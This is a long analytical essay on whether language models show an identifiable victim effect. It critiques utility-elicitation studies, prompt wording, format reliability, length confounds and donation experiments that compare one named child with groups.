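They report that the utility of the general outcome was roughly equal to the average over the candidates, and that the gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was −0.676. One would not expect this result if added detail severely distorted the utilities of capable models.

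However, the test is weaker evidence about victims than it might seem. A list of candidates for an election more than three years away can't be complete. The description of the experiment also omits the source of the candidates' probabilities, and the average can't be calculated without them. If the researchers chose the probabilities themselves, a gap could simply mean that the model expected a different nominee.

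Another possible cause of the trend is that less capable models give less consistent answers in general, so their utilities contain more error. The gap would then shrink with capability even if the models' underlying treatment of general outcomes stayed the same. For the explicit gambles, the researchers used the mean absolute error, which ignores direction, and they appear to have used a similar measure here. A bias towards concrete descriptions would produce gaps that nearly always have the same sign, so averaging the signed gaps in the existing data would be a simple way to look for it.

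The results date from February 2025, and the newest models in the study are from 2024. In 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and those utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The basic procedure therefore still works, but a consistent ranking doesn't have to follow the averaging rule. Someone would have to repeat the lottery test to find out whether current models follow it.

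### Outcomes as news

The argument so far assumes that a model imagines the event and values it. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* can be read differently, because it presents the outcomes as "observations about the state of the world". In 2025, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, reran parts of the study and argued that models may treat each outcome as a piece of news. The value of news depends on everything one can infer from it and on how much of it one already expected.

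The argument began with a strange result from GPT-4o-mini. Given a choice between receiving $30 and saving a Muslim who would otherwise die of a terminal illness, the model took the money 68% of the time. When nostalgebraist asked why, it replied that the money would bring it a tangible benefit and that the rescue came with too little context. It showed no sign of understanding that taking the money meant letting the person die. The choice is less shocking if the options are read as news. Doctors save people from deadly illnesses every day, so hearing about one more rescue changes little, but nobody expects to receive $30 out of nowhere.

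This example is weak evidence. The model almost always chose the rescue when the options were in the opposite order. Mantas Mazeika, *Utility Engineering*'s lead author, tried the question and found that the model chose the rescue more than 95% of the time. When nostalgebraist tried again, the model favoured the money by about 60% to 40% on some occasions and the rescue by about 90% to 10% on others. Mazeika also warned that models tend to invent reasons for a choice afterwards, so the explanation may not show how GPT-4o-mini had read the question.

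But Mazeika accepted the main point about the prompt. He said the researchers had intended the model to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies, relative to some assumed starting point, and had not meant the options to be mutually exclusive. He agreed that the paper should have made this clearer.

According to nostalgebraist, this undermined one of the paper's most striking claims, that GPT-4o values lives in the United States far below lives in some other countries. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that someone there has survived who would otherwise have died of it is simply good. Malaria is very rare in the United States, so the same news from there may be a sign of an outbreak. A person who values Nigerian and American lives equally could reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria, and might even consider the American news bad on balance.

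Before nostalgebraist raised the malaria example, Mazeika had explained why the clause "who would otherwise die" was there. The first version of the experiment left it out, and the researchers added it in case the models were assuming that healthcare in a rich country would probably save the patients anyway, so that rescuing them would achieve less. Mazeika reported that adding the clause barely changed the sizes of the utilities, which is good evidence that assumptions about healthcare did not cause the differences between countries.

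The clause doesn't rule out the malaria argument, though. Readers learn from both versions of the outcome that someone was seriously ill, so any bad news about the spread of a disease is present with or without the clause. Political scientists have run into the same limitation in surveys, and Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey studied it in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). According to a summary by PoliSciData, they found that adding background details to a story evens out readers' assumptions about those details and closely related matters, but not about everything else.

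However, malaria is a favourable example for nostalgebraist. The experiment was about terminal illness, which is common in every country. News that ten Americans had a terminal illness would hardly suggest an outbreak, so this kind of inference probably can't explain why GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth about six American ones.

The stronger evidence came from a change to the prompt. In nostalgebraist's version, each option also states what happens to the people in the other option, so that saving 600 Christians means that 500 Muslims die, and the reverse. This gets rid of the reading on which both groups might survive. The exchange rates for GPT-4o moved much closer to one:

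| Lives with equal fitted utility | Original prompt | Prompt that states both consequences |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Much of the apparent inequality between groups therefore depended on what the prompt left unstated. The new prompt may also have affected the results because developers train models to avoid discriminating, and an option in which the members of one religion live and those of another die looks like a test of discrimination. Mazeika thought the two prompts describe different states of the world, so he wouldn't expect identical utilities.

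Neither of them discussed abstract and concrete descriptions, but the idea of news has a surprising consequence for them. Jeffrey's rule applies to any statement, including "A is either true or false", which covers every possibility. The value of the world as the model already expects it to be is therefore:

V(world as expected) = P(A) × V(A) + P(not A) × V(not A)

If A is certain, P(not A) is zero and V(A) equals the expected value of the world, so learning A is neither good nor bad news. Taken literally, "A person is harmed" is certain, because somebody gets hurt every minute. Its value as news is therefore zero, compared with −7.1 in the example above, which assumed one particular accident. "Maria Delgado, a 34-year-old woman, breaks her leg in a fall at home" isn't certain, so it is bad news.

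A model that read outcomes in this way would rate concrete harms as worse than abstract ones. It would also rate the rescue of a particular child as better than "A child is saved", because some child is saved every day anyway. These ratings would look like the identifiable victim effect, but they require no special concern for identified people. To rule out this literal reading, experimenters have to start both descriptions from the same extra event, for example "In an accident that would not otherwise have happened, one person is harmed."

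### What a name reveals

Even adding only a name, which leaves the injury and the circumstances unchanged, gives information about the person. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) describes how GPT models guessed the characteristics of 263 users of the social network X. The models got the user's gender right about 94% of the time from the username and display name alone. The names gave partial clues to race and weak ones to age.

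People also infer social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, found this in five studies with between 1,004 and 5,631 participants each. This matters for the many discrimination studies in which experimenters change the name on an application and attribute any difference in treatment to race. If a name signals several characteristics, they can't attribute the effect to any one of them. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) raises the same concern about experiments with US state legislators.

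Models respond to these signals even when the choice of name has no consequences. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and the preferences varied greatly with the sentence. The results suggest that an experiment which uses only the name Maria Delgado will measure a mixture of the effect of identifying a person and the model's associations with that name, although filling in a blank isn't the same as valuing a person's welfare.

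The averaging rule can separate the effect of information about the victim from the effect of identification itself. A 34-year-old woman who breaks her leg has some name, so the value of the unnamed description is an average over all the names she might have. If a model rates the accident as worse for a woman with one kind of name, it must rate it as less bad for women with other names to keep that average the same. Information about the victim can therefore raise or lower the value, but the changes cancel out over all names, whereas an effect of identification itself would shift the value in the same direction for every name.

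Suppose a model values the unnamed woman's accident at −5. Ratings of −4, −5 and −6 for three equally likely names would be consistent with that value because they average −5, but ratings of −7, −8 and −9 would not. The differences between names might well be objectionable for other reasons, even when the average is consistent. An experimenter could draw a large sample of names in proportion to how common they are among women of that age, ask about each one separately, and compare the average rating with the rating for the unnamed woman.

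A defender of the model might reply that including a name in the description can itself make an outcome better or worse. Philosophers have long worried about this kind of reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing the options in finer detail can make almost any apparently irrational preference look rational, and the theory then no longer excludes anything. Some philosophers accept this and use the theory only to organise a person's beliefs and desires. Others limit the features that may reasonably make a difference. For victims, a sensible limit is to count only features of the event itself. The woman in the unnamed description also has a name, and leaving it out does not change how much her leg hurts.

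### Victims already chosen but not described

Small and Loewenstein faced the same problem with human donors. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, they note that even a detail as trivial as a name might make people sympathise with a certain kind of person, and that the kind of person could then explain the result. They avoided this by identifying the victim without describing them.

In the laboratory experiment, students who had kept their $10 could give some of it to one who had lost it. Those who drew that person's number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards (d of about 0.6). Both groups knew they would never find out who the person was.

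In the field experiment, every letter asked for donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, and described the same four families. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the neediest of them and $2.33 when it had not, an effect size (d) of about 0.26.

Jeffrey's rule implies that the timing should make no difference. The same four families could receive the house in both cases, with the same probabilities, so the averages are equal. A donor might still suspect that a charity which hasn't chosen yet is less organised, or that its house will go to a less needy family. Small and Loewenstein therefore showed the letters to another 42 students and asked how likely the money was to pay for a home and how needy the family would be. On a seven-point scale, the answers to each question differed by only 0.1 between the two letters.

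The p-values of 0.02 and 0.05 are not strong evidence, and a survey of 42 people could miss a small difference in what donors assumed. The survey also showed no sign that people felt more sympathy for a family the charity had already chosen, so the researchers' explanation in terms of emotion remains a conjecture.

The design would be easy to adapt for a language model. Each prompt could begin with patients numbered 1 to 10, who all have the same illness, and a lottery that gives one of them a treatment next Friday. The prompts would differ only in how they describe the lottery.

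| Lottery | What the averaging rule requires |
|---|---|
| It will choose one of the patients tomorrow. | The starting value |
| It chose one of the patients yesterday. | The same value |
| It chose patient 7 yesterday. | The same value, averaged over all ten numbers |
| It chose patient 7, Maria Delgado, yesterday. | The same value, averaged over the names of all ten patients |

The fixed date for the treatment matters because a model might otherwise assume that an earlier draw means earlier help. The experimenter should have the model compare each version with the same set of other outcomes, such as sums of money, in separate conversations. A model that saw two versions side by side would probably notice that only the timing had changed and rate them equally. The illness, the numbers and the names should vary from trial to trial, since repeating one prompt would mostly produce the same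 answer.

If the value rose between the first version and the second, the model would be responding to identification alone, and extra information could not justify the increase. If the value rose only when the name appeared, and did so for all ten names, that would also break the rule, but the cause could be the name's vividness or the added length.

The human experiments used a real lottery, which is harder to copy with a language model. Some students had already drawn a number when they made their decision, and others had not. In a hypothetical prompt, no lottery takes place, so the versions differ only in the tense of a verb. A researcher could fix this by running a real draw among real recipients, before or after the model answers, and paying out whatever the model decides to give.

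## The view that the difference comes from the measurement

On the measurement view, it is doubtful that a model's answers reflect how it values the outcomes, although people who disagree about whether the model is biased or rational usually agree that they do. A gap between "A person is harmed" and "Maria breaks her leg" may depend on how researchers ask, and the same model could show no gap, or the opposite one, if they asked differently.

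### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

The best evidence for this view is Hung's August 2026 comparison of five question formats. Besides the forced choice and the direct question about exchange rates, he used two versions of the game about collecting points, one giving the severity of the penalty in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth format, the model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose. He collected five answers to every question.

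He analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. A researcher who measures something once might have got a different result with another format or on another occasion. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in the scores comes from each of these choices.

Suppose that in a forced choice, one model ranks free time above engaging work and another ranks them in reverse. If both models keep these rankings in every format, the difference comes from the models. If they swap rankings whenever the format changes, each experiment will show a clear difference between them, but the rankings found in one format won't hold in the next. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction of model, format and outcome.

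The table shows how the variation in Hung's scores divides up for the five models that gave enough usable answers.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, the same for all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Format and outcome, the same for all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome, the same in all formats | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, format and outcome together | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
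| Differences between repeats of the same question | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Only the two rows that begin with "Model" measure differences between models. The stable part of these differences is 0.0279, and the part that changes with the format is 0.1963. Hung's 87.6% is the second part divided by the sum of the two.

The same numbers show how reliable the measurement is. The generalisability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in the models' scores across the 15 outcomes a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce:

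G = M / ( M + F/n + R/(n × r) )

M is the stable variance between models (0.0279), F is the part that changes with the format (0.1963) and R is the variance between repeats (0.3279). The number of formats is n, and r is the number of repeats in each. With five formats and five repeats:

G = 0.0279 / ( 0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25 ) ≈ 0.348

Psychologists conventionally want at least 0.80 before they use a test to decide about an individual case. To reach that level, the last two terms of the sum must together fall to a quarter of M, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, they add up to 0.2619/n, so n must be about 37.5, which means 38 formats.

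Repeating the same question helps very little. With a single format and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051, and even an unlimited number of repeats would raise it only to 0.124, because repetition doesn't reduce F.

The figure of 38 is a rough projection that assumes new formats would disagree about as much as these five do. It also depends heavily on the ratio of F to M, which changes when Hung leaves out a model, a format or some of the outcomes. With unlimited repeats, reaching 0.80 would take 28 formats, but the range of his estimates allows anything from 14 to 57.

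The average also hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient is 0.894 for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, so a new set of formats would probably give much the same answer. It is zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights and memory between conversations. Some preferences therefore carry over from one format to another, and an effect of wording could too.

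### What this means for comparing two wordings

Hung used only one wording of each outcome, so his percentages don't directly measure how stable an effect of wording would be. His closest test is the points game, which has one version in numbers and one in words. The two versions put the 15 outcomes in a similar order (a correlation of 0.86, averaged over the models). The forced choice, however, correlated at only 0.01 with the version in numbers and −0.29 with the version in words. The negative value could be an error, since Hung had to write part of the verbal scale himself. Still, changing the format seems to have mattered much more than changing the words within it.

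Most experiments on wording use a single format. In Raiyan's, for example, the main result is nearly always a whole number of dollars out of five. Averaging over sixteen models doesn't remove the effect of the format, because a format can affect all models in the same way. In the table above, the variation that all models share is larger for the combination of format and outcome (0.3124) than for the outcome alone (0.1883). By this measure, only about 38% of the ranking that models have in common would carry over to another format.

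There is a good reply to this argument. Shutdown and free time are very different outcomes, so a format can easily affect them differently. Two descriptions of a broken leg have much more in common, and anything a format does equally to both cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other:

measured gap = [ V(concrete) − V(abstract) ] + [ E(concrete) − E(abstract) ] + chance

V is the value the model assigns to the outcome, and E is the effect of the format on the answer. If a donation question raises every answer by 50 cents, E is the same for both descriptions and cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. An artefact common to all wordings therefore can't explain a difference between two of them. To explain the gap, a critic has to find something that affects answers to one description more than the other. The lack of an "it depends" option could affect answers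 to the abstract description more, because it leaves more details unspecified.

The obvious test is to put the same pair of descriptions into several unrelated formats, such as a forced choice, a donation and the points game. A gap that kept its direction in all three would be hard to attribute to any one of them. Adding a format that closely resembles one of these would help much less. For example, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice had a correlation of 0.99 in Hung's data, so they are nearly the same measurement.

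### Answers at the limit of the scale

A scale can't record a preference that goes past its end. In Raiyan's Experiment 1, two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, always gave five dollars. They may have valued the two causes equally or wanted to give one of them much more.

Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Granite 3.3 8B, always gave $5.00 to the named child but less in response to the statistics. With a larger budget, the gap in dollars between the two might have been wider.

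A ceiling can also make Cohen's d misleadingly large. Suppose a model gives $5 to the named child all ten times, and in response to the statistics gives $4 nine times and $3 once. The gap is only $1.10, but the answers vary so little that d is about 4.9. If the model's donations had a standard deviation of $1.20, the same gap would give a d of about 0.9. Raiyan points out that the largest effect in his study, a d of 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct in one condition of Experiment 6, arose in this way. Comparisons between models at or near a ceiling should therefore use the gap in dollars as well as d.

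The two models that always gave $5 did not create the pooled effect, since d rose from 0.223 to 0.265 when Raiyan removed them. Most of the rise is arithmetic, because dropping two zeros from an average of sixteen values would increase 0.223 to about 0.255. The rise doesn't show what the two models would have done with more money to give. The doubts about which trials went into the 0.223 also apply to the 0.265.

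Hung ran into the same problem at the bottom of a scale. When he asked for exchange rates, Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero on every item he could score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 96% of them. A similar problem can occur with forced choice. If a model prefers every rescue to every sum of money, twenty times out of twenty, comparisons with money can't show whether it values one description of the rescue more than another. The experimenter has to include outcomes close enough in value that the model sometimes picks each one.

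### Whether models prefer the longer text

A concrete description is usually longer than an abstract one, so a model that favoured long texts would seem to favour concrete descriptions. In Raiyan's Experiment 1, the main text about Rokia has 85 words and the main statistical text has 64. In Experiment 10, Rokia's story has about 95 words and the statistics for Mali about 40, and the gap in donations was about four times as large as in Experiment 1. Both the gap in length and the gap in donations were therefore larger in Experiment 10, although much else changed between the two experiments.

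Experiment 8 partly tests whether longer descriptions increase donations. The full description of one sick child has 92 words and that of eight has 244, but donations averaged about $3.60 for both. If every extra word increased the donation, the longer text should have received much more, especially as it describes seven more children in danger. Length could still have a weaker effect. Without personal details, both texts have just over 40 words. Adding the details raised donations by 26 cents for the single child and by 46 cents for the group, whose text grew far more.

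These models saw one text at a time. In a forced choice, the longer and shorter options appear side by side, so length might matter more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, panels of language models picked the better of two pieces of writing. For essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, longer texts won more often, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.27 between length and the judges' choices. But the longer texts may have been better, and judging writing is different from choosing which of two events should happen. The result is a reason to control for length in forced choices, but it doesn't prove that length distorts them.

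Comparing good outcomes with bad ones would help to separate the two causes. A model that picks longer texts would choose the detailed version more often for both a rescue and an accident. A model that gives extra weight to vivid victims would choose the detailed rescue more often but the detailed accident less often, because the detail would make the accident seem worse. Donation experiments can't make this comparison, since every victim needs help and the model can only give more or less.

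A more direct control is to pad the shorter text with empty words, as in the nineteen-word version of "A person is harmed". Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, did this with descriptions of photographs. They had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of short captions by people, one that said the same thing in more words and one that added details from other captions of the same picture. Thirty people then compared descriptions, including wordy and detailed versions of equal length. They preferred the detailed ones, so length alone couldn't explain their preference.

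The same approach would work for outcomes:

| | 6 words | 18 words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A child recovers from an illness. | It is the case that a child who has had an illness recovers from the illness in question. |
| Concrete | Lena, aged six, recovers from measles. | It is the case that Lena, who is aged six and has had measles, recovers from the measles. |

A model will favour the right-hand column in both rows if only length matters, and the lower row in both columns if only detail matters. The experimenter should have the model compare all four descriptions with the same set of other outcomes. This design removes the effect of length but not that of the extra information.

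The padding also needs checking. Kapur and colleagues tested how reliably each description could be matched to its own photograph among 5,000, using a program that scores how well a text fits an image. The correct photograph had an average rank of about 27 for the original captions but 34 for the wordy ones, so the extra words had made the descriptions slightly less distinctive, though they suggest that the program may have seen the original captions in training. Starting an outcome with "It is the case that" could also have an unintended effect, because the phrase sounds unnatural and might make a model less likely to choose the outcome. Using several kinds of padding would make such an effect less likely to decide the result.

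### Whether detail makes a case look real

In his criticism of *Utility Engineering*, nostalgebraist also questioned whether models treat such questions as real. One of the study's open questions asks which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. This question is clearly hypothetical. He argued that when people use models for real work, their requests are longer and messier, with many more details about the situation and what they want.

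In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Mazeika argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does, so its answer about the painting already counts as behaviour. This is fair for a system that acts by producing text, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same answer if it believed its choice would save one painting and destroy the others.

This matters for wording because detail may make a case look more real. "A person is harmed" reads like a questionnaire item, while a paragraph about Maria, the stairs and the neighbour reads more like a report of a real event. A model that took more care over apparently real cases would then respond more strongly to the concrete description, even if it had no special concern for named or vividly described people. Detail could also have the opposite effect, since a detailed story about Rokia might resemble a famous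 psychology experiment and so look less real.

An experimenter could separate the two by putting the realistic details outside the description of the victim. For example, both versions could appear in the same long email from a charity worker, with a date, a reference number and irrelevant remarks about a delayed delivery. Only the sentence about the victim would change. If the gap appeared in a bare questionnaire but not in the email, realism would be a likely cause. If the gap were the same in both, the details about the victim would matter for some other reason.

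### Preferences without effort

A model might rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this by offering models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good work.

The outcomes in the forced choices concerned lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, and various policies. After the researchers had fitted the utilities, each of the seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the outcomes offered, then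 chose the better entry in each of the 8,400 pairs.

The researchers made three other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their entries and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry from the first prompt in each comparison, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
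| Appeal for the greatest possible effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcome made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't help either. The models could have done better, since the high-utility outcomes produced no better work than an ordinary prompt, and the appeal for effort easily beat that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

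The models' work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The harmful outcomes used the same competition and were just as hypothetical as the others, so the models didn't simply dismiss them as fictional. However, the models may have learned to react to harmful text whether or not they think the harm is real.

The result suggests that a change in fitted utility caused by wording may have little effect on how a model behaves elsewhere. If promising a model an outcome from the top third of its ranking instead of the bottom third doesn't improve its essays, the smaller shift from adding a name or a story probably won't either. An experiment could test this by promising the same rescue in abstract and concrete terms. It would need to control for emotional language, which might change the style of the essay without motivating the model.

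Effort is a demanding test of a preference, though. A translator can care which charity receives a donation and still translate no better when her favourite would receive it. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which would explain why a direct appeal works when a promised reward doesn't. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effect on task performance.

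Preferences may therefore influence a model's choices even if they don't influence its effort. This matters because a charity that asks a model which of two appeals to fund is asking for a choice. If the more detailed appeal wins because of its length or the format of the question, the other applicant still loses the money. The charity could check for this by giving the model the same appeals at different lengths, in the question format the charity normally uses.

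## Which details change a model's answer

The three views predict different results when a researcher adds details one at a time. If models have inherited the identifiable victim effect, a name should raise donations because it singles out a person, and the increase should be larger for one victim than for a group. If models respond to information, a detail should matter only when it changes the model's estimate of how badly someone needs help or how much good the money would do, and it could lower donations as well as raise them. If the measurement causes the difference, answers should depend on features of the prompt, such as text length or the limits of the donation scale.

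Raiyan's Experiments 7, 8 and 9 vary the details and the number of victims. As in his other experiments, a model can give a whole number of dollars from zero to five. The averages below cover all sixteen models.

### From "a person in need" to a life story

Experiment 9 describes one victim at six levels of detail. It produced 6,148 answers, or just over 1,000 per level.

| Level | Description | Average donation |
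|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person in need | $3.27 to $3.48 |
| 2 | A 7-year-old child in need | $3.65 to $3.86 |
| 3 | A 7-year-old girl in need | between levels 2 and 5 |
| 4 | Rokia, a 7-year-old girl in need | between levels 2 and 5 |
| 5 | Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali | $3.27 |
| 6 | A full life story | $3.62 |

Raiyan gives exact averages only for levels 5 and 6 and plots the others on a chart, but his description is enough to work out the ranges in the table. He reports that adding the age raised donations by $0.38, the largest step between levels. Adding gender, name and location then lowered them to $3.27, the lowest average of any level. Level 1 therefore received at least $3.27 and level 2 at least $3.65. The upper limits follow from the $3.46 average over all six levels, assuming each level had about the same number of answers.

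Age alone therefore did at least as well as the whole life story. Age, gender, name and location together did no better than the bare description.

This is hard to reconcile with the inherited-bias view. The name turns "a girl" into a particular person, yet donations had fallen by the time the text included it. The story added 35 cents, which fits the view better because a story is vivid, but the story also contains facts about the danger, such as Rokia's weight of 28 pounds. Length can't explain the pattern either, since level 5 is longer than level 2 and received at least 38 cents less.

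Vulnerability is a better explanation for the effect of age. Most people are adults, but a seven-year-old can't earn a living and has more years of life to lose. A model that gave according to need alone could reasonably give more to "a 7-year-old child in need" than to "a person in need". Raiyan acknowledges that age and gender may make a victim seem more vulnerable as well as more identifiable, so his levels measure a mixture of the two.

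An experimenter can use the averaging rule to separate them, as with names. If the age of seven raises the donation, some other ages must lower it. The experimenter could also try "a 40-year-old in need" and "a 70-year-old in need". If the donation rose at every age, that would violate the rule.

The wording of level 1 is also in some doubt. Raiyan gives it as "A person in need" in his description of the method but as "a child" in an appendix. If the models were given "a child", the age of seven added little information about vulnerability, because hunger is more dangerous for younger children. The 38 cents would then be much harder to justify.

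By the same rule, if "girl" lowers the donation, "boy" has to raise it. According to the appendix, the texts about single victims drew equally on eight children, four girls and four boys. If that was also true of Experiment 9, the average at level 3 includes both genders and should equal the average at level 2, so any real fall between the two levels would break the rule.

It is easier to argue that location adds information, because a seven-year-old girl could live anywhere and level 5 places her in Mali. The same models gave 28 cents less to a Malian child than to an American one in Experiment 10. But the full story is also set in Mali, and it received 35 cents more than level 5. The fall at level 5 may also have a simpler cause. In the wording that Raiyan prints, levels 1 to 4 all contain the words "in need", and level 5 does not. If the models saw those exact phrases, some of the fall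 may have come from removing the mention of need rather than adding the location.

### Demographic detail fatigue

Raiyan attributes the fall to what he calls demographic detail fatigue. He suggests that a few facts such as age, gender and place make the victim look like a data point, and that only a full story makes the victim seem like a person again. The idea is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. Experiment 9 also always adds the facts in the same order, so any effect of fatigue can't be separated from the effects of gender, name and location, which it adds after age.

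Experiment 8 gives a partial check, because it also has versions that give only an age and versions that give an age and a name. Raiyan doesn't state the averages for these two middle versions, but their combined average can be estimated from the overall average of $3.45. Across the texts about one child and those about eight, donations averaged $3.23 without any details, about $3.48 over the two middle versions and $3.60 with full stories. About two-thirds of the increase therefore occurred without a story. A change from "person" to "child" can't explain the increase, because the version without details already mentions a child.

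These figures show no fatigue, but they don't rule it out. An average over two versions could hide a drop between them, and Experiment 8 has no version that stops at the location, which was the version with the lowest donations in Experiment 9.

The models' ratings of their own sympathy and distress could provide another check. If a list of facts makes a victim seem less like a person, these ratings should dip at the same levels as donations. The prompt for Experiment 9 asked for the ratings, but Raiyan reports only the donations.

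A better experiment would include or omit each of the four facts independently, which gives sixteen texts. If the fatigue explanation is right, donations should fall as the number of facts rises, whichever facts they are. If the cause is Mali or the missing words "in need", donations should fall only in the texts with that feature. The experimenter should also try non-demographic facts that make a person more distinctive, such as "she likes drawing".

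It would also help to know whether individual models show the rise and fall. Raiyan treats the patterns in Experiments 7, 8 and 9 as stable because the overall averages barely change with temperature (in Experiment 9, from $3.456 at temperature 0 to $3.462 at 0.7). But an overall average can stay the same even if the order of the levels changes, so this comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

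### One child or eight

Experiment 8 closely follows Kogut and Ritov, who asked 247 students in Jerusalem to help pay for the treatment of one sick child or of eight. The table compares average donations in both studies. The human figures are presumably in shekels, the currency of the appeal. In the fullest description, the students saw a picture with a name and an age, and the models read a life story.

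| Description | Students, one child | Students, eight children | Models, one child | Models, eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 47.17 | 44.11 | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 | not stated | not stated |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 | not stated | not stated |
| Fullest description | 83.90 | 43.48 | $3.60 | $3.59 |

Among the students, details made a difference only for the single child. Stating the child's age seemed to lower donations, though this could easily be chance, and only the version with a picture drew significantly higher donations than the version without details. In models, age seems to be one of the most effective details, and full identification raised donations more for the group than for the single child.

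A model that had simply copied the human pattern would have done the opposite, which is an objection to the inherited-bias view. Doubts about the human pattern weaken this objection, since the large replication described earlier found no sign that identification helps a single child more than a group. But those doubts also leave the inherited-bias view with no clear prediction about groups.

The information view also has some difficulty explaining the result, because the group's stories mostly describe smiles, hair and hobbies, which don't change how much the children need treatment. The stories do add that each child weighs far less than is healthy, which the version without details leaves out. The measurement view offers a simple explanation, since adding details also lengthened the text about the group far more.

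With full stories, one child received $3.598 and eight children received $3.594. Raiyan calls this perfect quantity neglect, meaning the number of victims made no difference. This seems like an obvious mistake, because saving eight lives is better than saving one.

Whether it is a mistake to give no more to eight sick children than to one depends on the price of treatment. If treatment costs $1,000 per child, a $5 donation pays for one two-hundredth of a child's treatment in either case, so a donor who wants to do the most good has no reason to give more to the group. If $1,000 pays for all eight children, the same $5 does eight times as much good when it goes to the group.

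Kogut and Ritov told all participants that treatment would cost 1,500,000 shekels, whether for one child or for all eight, so people who gave the same amount in both cases were ignoring how many children the money would treat. Raiyan's texts mention only "adequate funding". A model could reasonably assume that eight children need eight times as much money as one, which would make equal donations sensible.

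This doesn't explain why the group received 20 cents less than the single child when the text gave no details. If the money does as much good in both cases, donations should be equal with or without stories. A preference for single victims could explain the gap, but full identification removed the gap, whereas the human literature suggests it should have widened it.

### Whether distress explains the donations

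Kogut and Ritov found that people reported more distress about a single identified child than in any other condition, and they considered this emotion a major source of the effect. To see whether the same is true of models, Raiyan had them rate five feelings of distress, such as worry and sadness, and five of empathic concern, such as sympathy and compassion, on a scale from 1 to 7. He then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

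c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

Here c is the total effect of identification on donations, a₁ is the effect of identification on reported distress, and b₁ is the link between distress and donations when identification and empathic concern are held constant. The product a₁b₁ is the part of the total effect that passes through distress, and a₂b₂ is the part that passes through empathic concern. The remainder, c′, is the direct effect.

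The total effect was 0.41. Distress accounted for 0.111 of it (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.156), or 27.1%, and empathic concern accounted for 0.024, or 5.9%. Neither accounted for the remaining two-thirds or so. The effect through distress was stronger for single victims than for groups, which resembles the human findings.

The order of the questions undermines this result. The model has to state its donation first and then its ratings, in the same reply. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, the donation can influence the ratings but not the other way around. A model that has given five dollars may report strong distress only because that fits the donation.

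A mediation analysis can't detect whether a model based its distress rating on its donation. Suppose identification raises donations by 40 cents, and the model then writes a distress rating that matches its donation plus random variation equal to that already in the donations. The analysis would attribute 20 of the 40 cents to distress, even though distress had no influence on the donation.

Something like distress may still arise inside the model while it reads and affect both the donation and the later ratings. Raiyan points to 2026 research by Anthropic that found emotion-like representations inside a model and showed that they influence its behaviour. He accepts that the research does not establish that they cause the identifiable victim effect. Researchers could test the idea by measuring these representations before the model answers, then weakening them to see whether the preference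 for identified victims shrinks.

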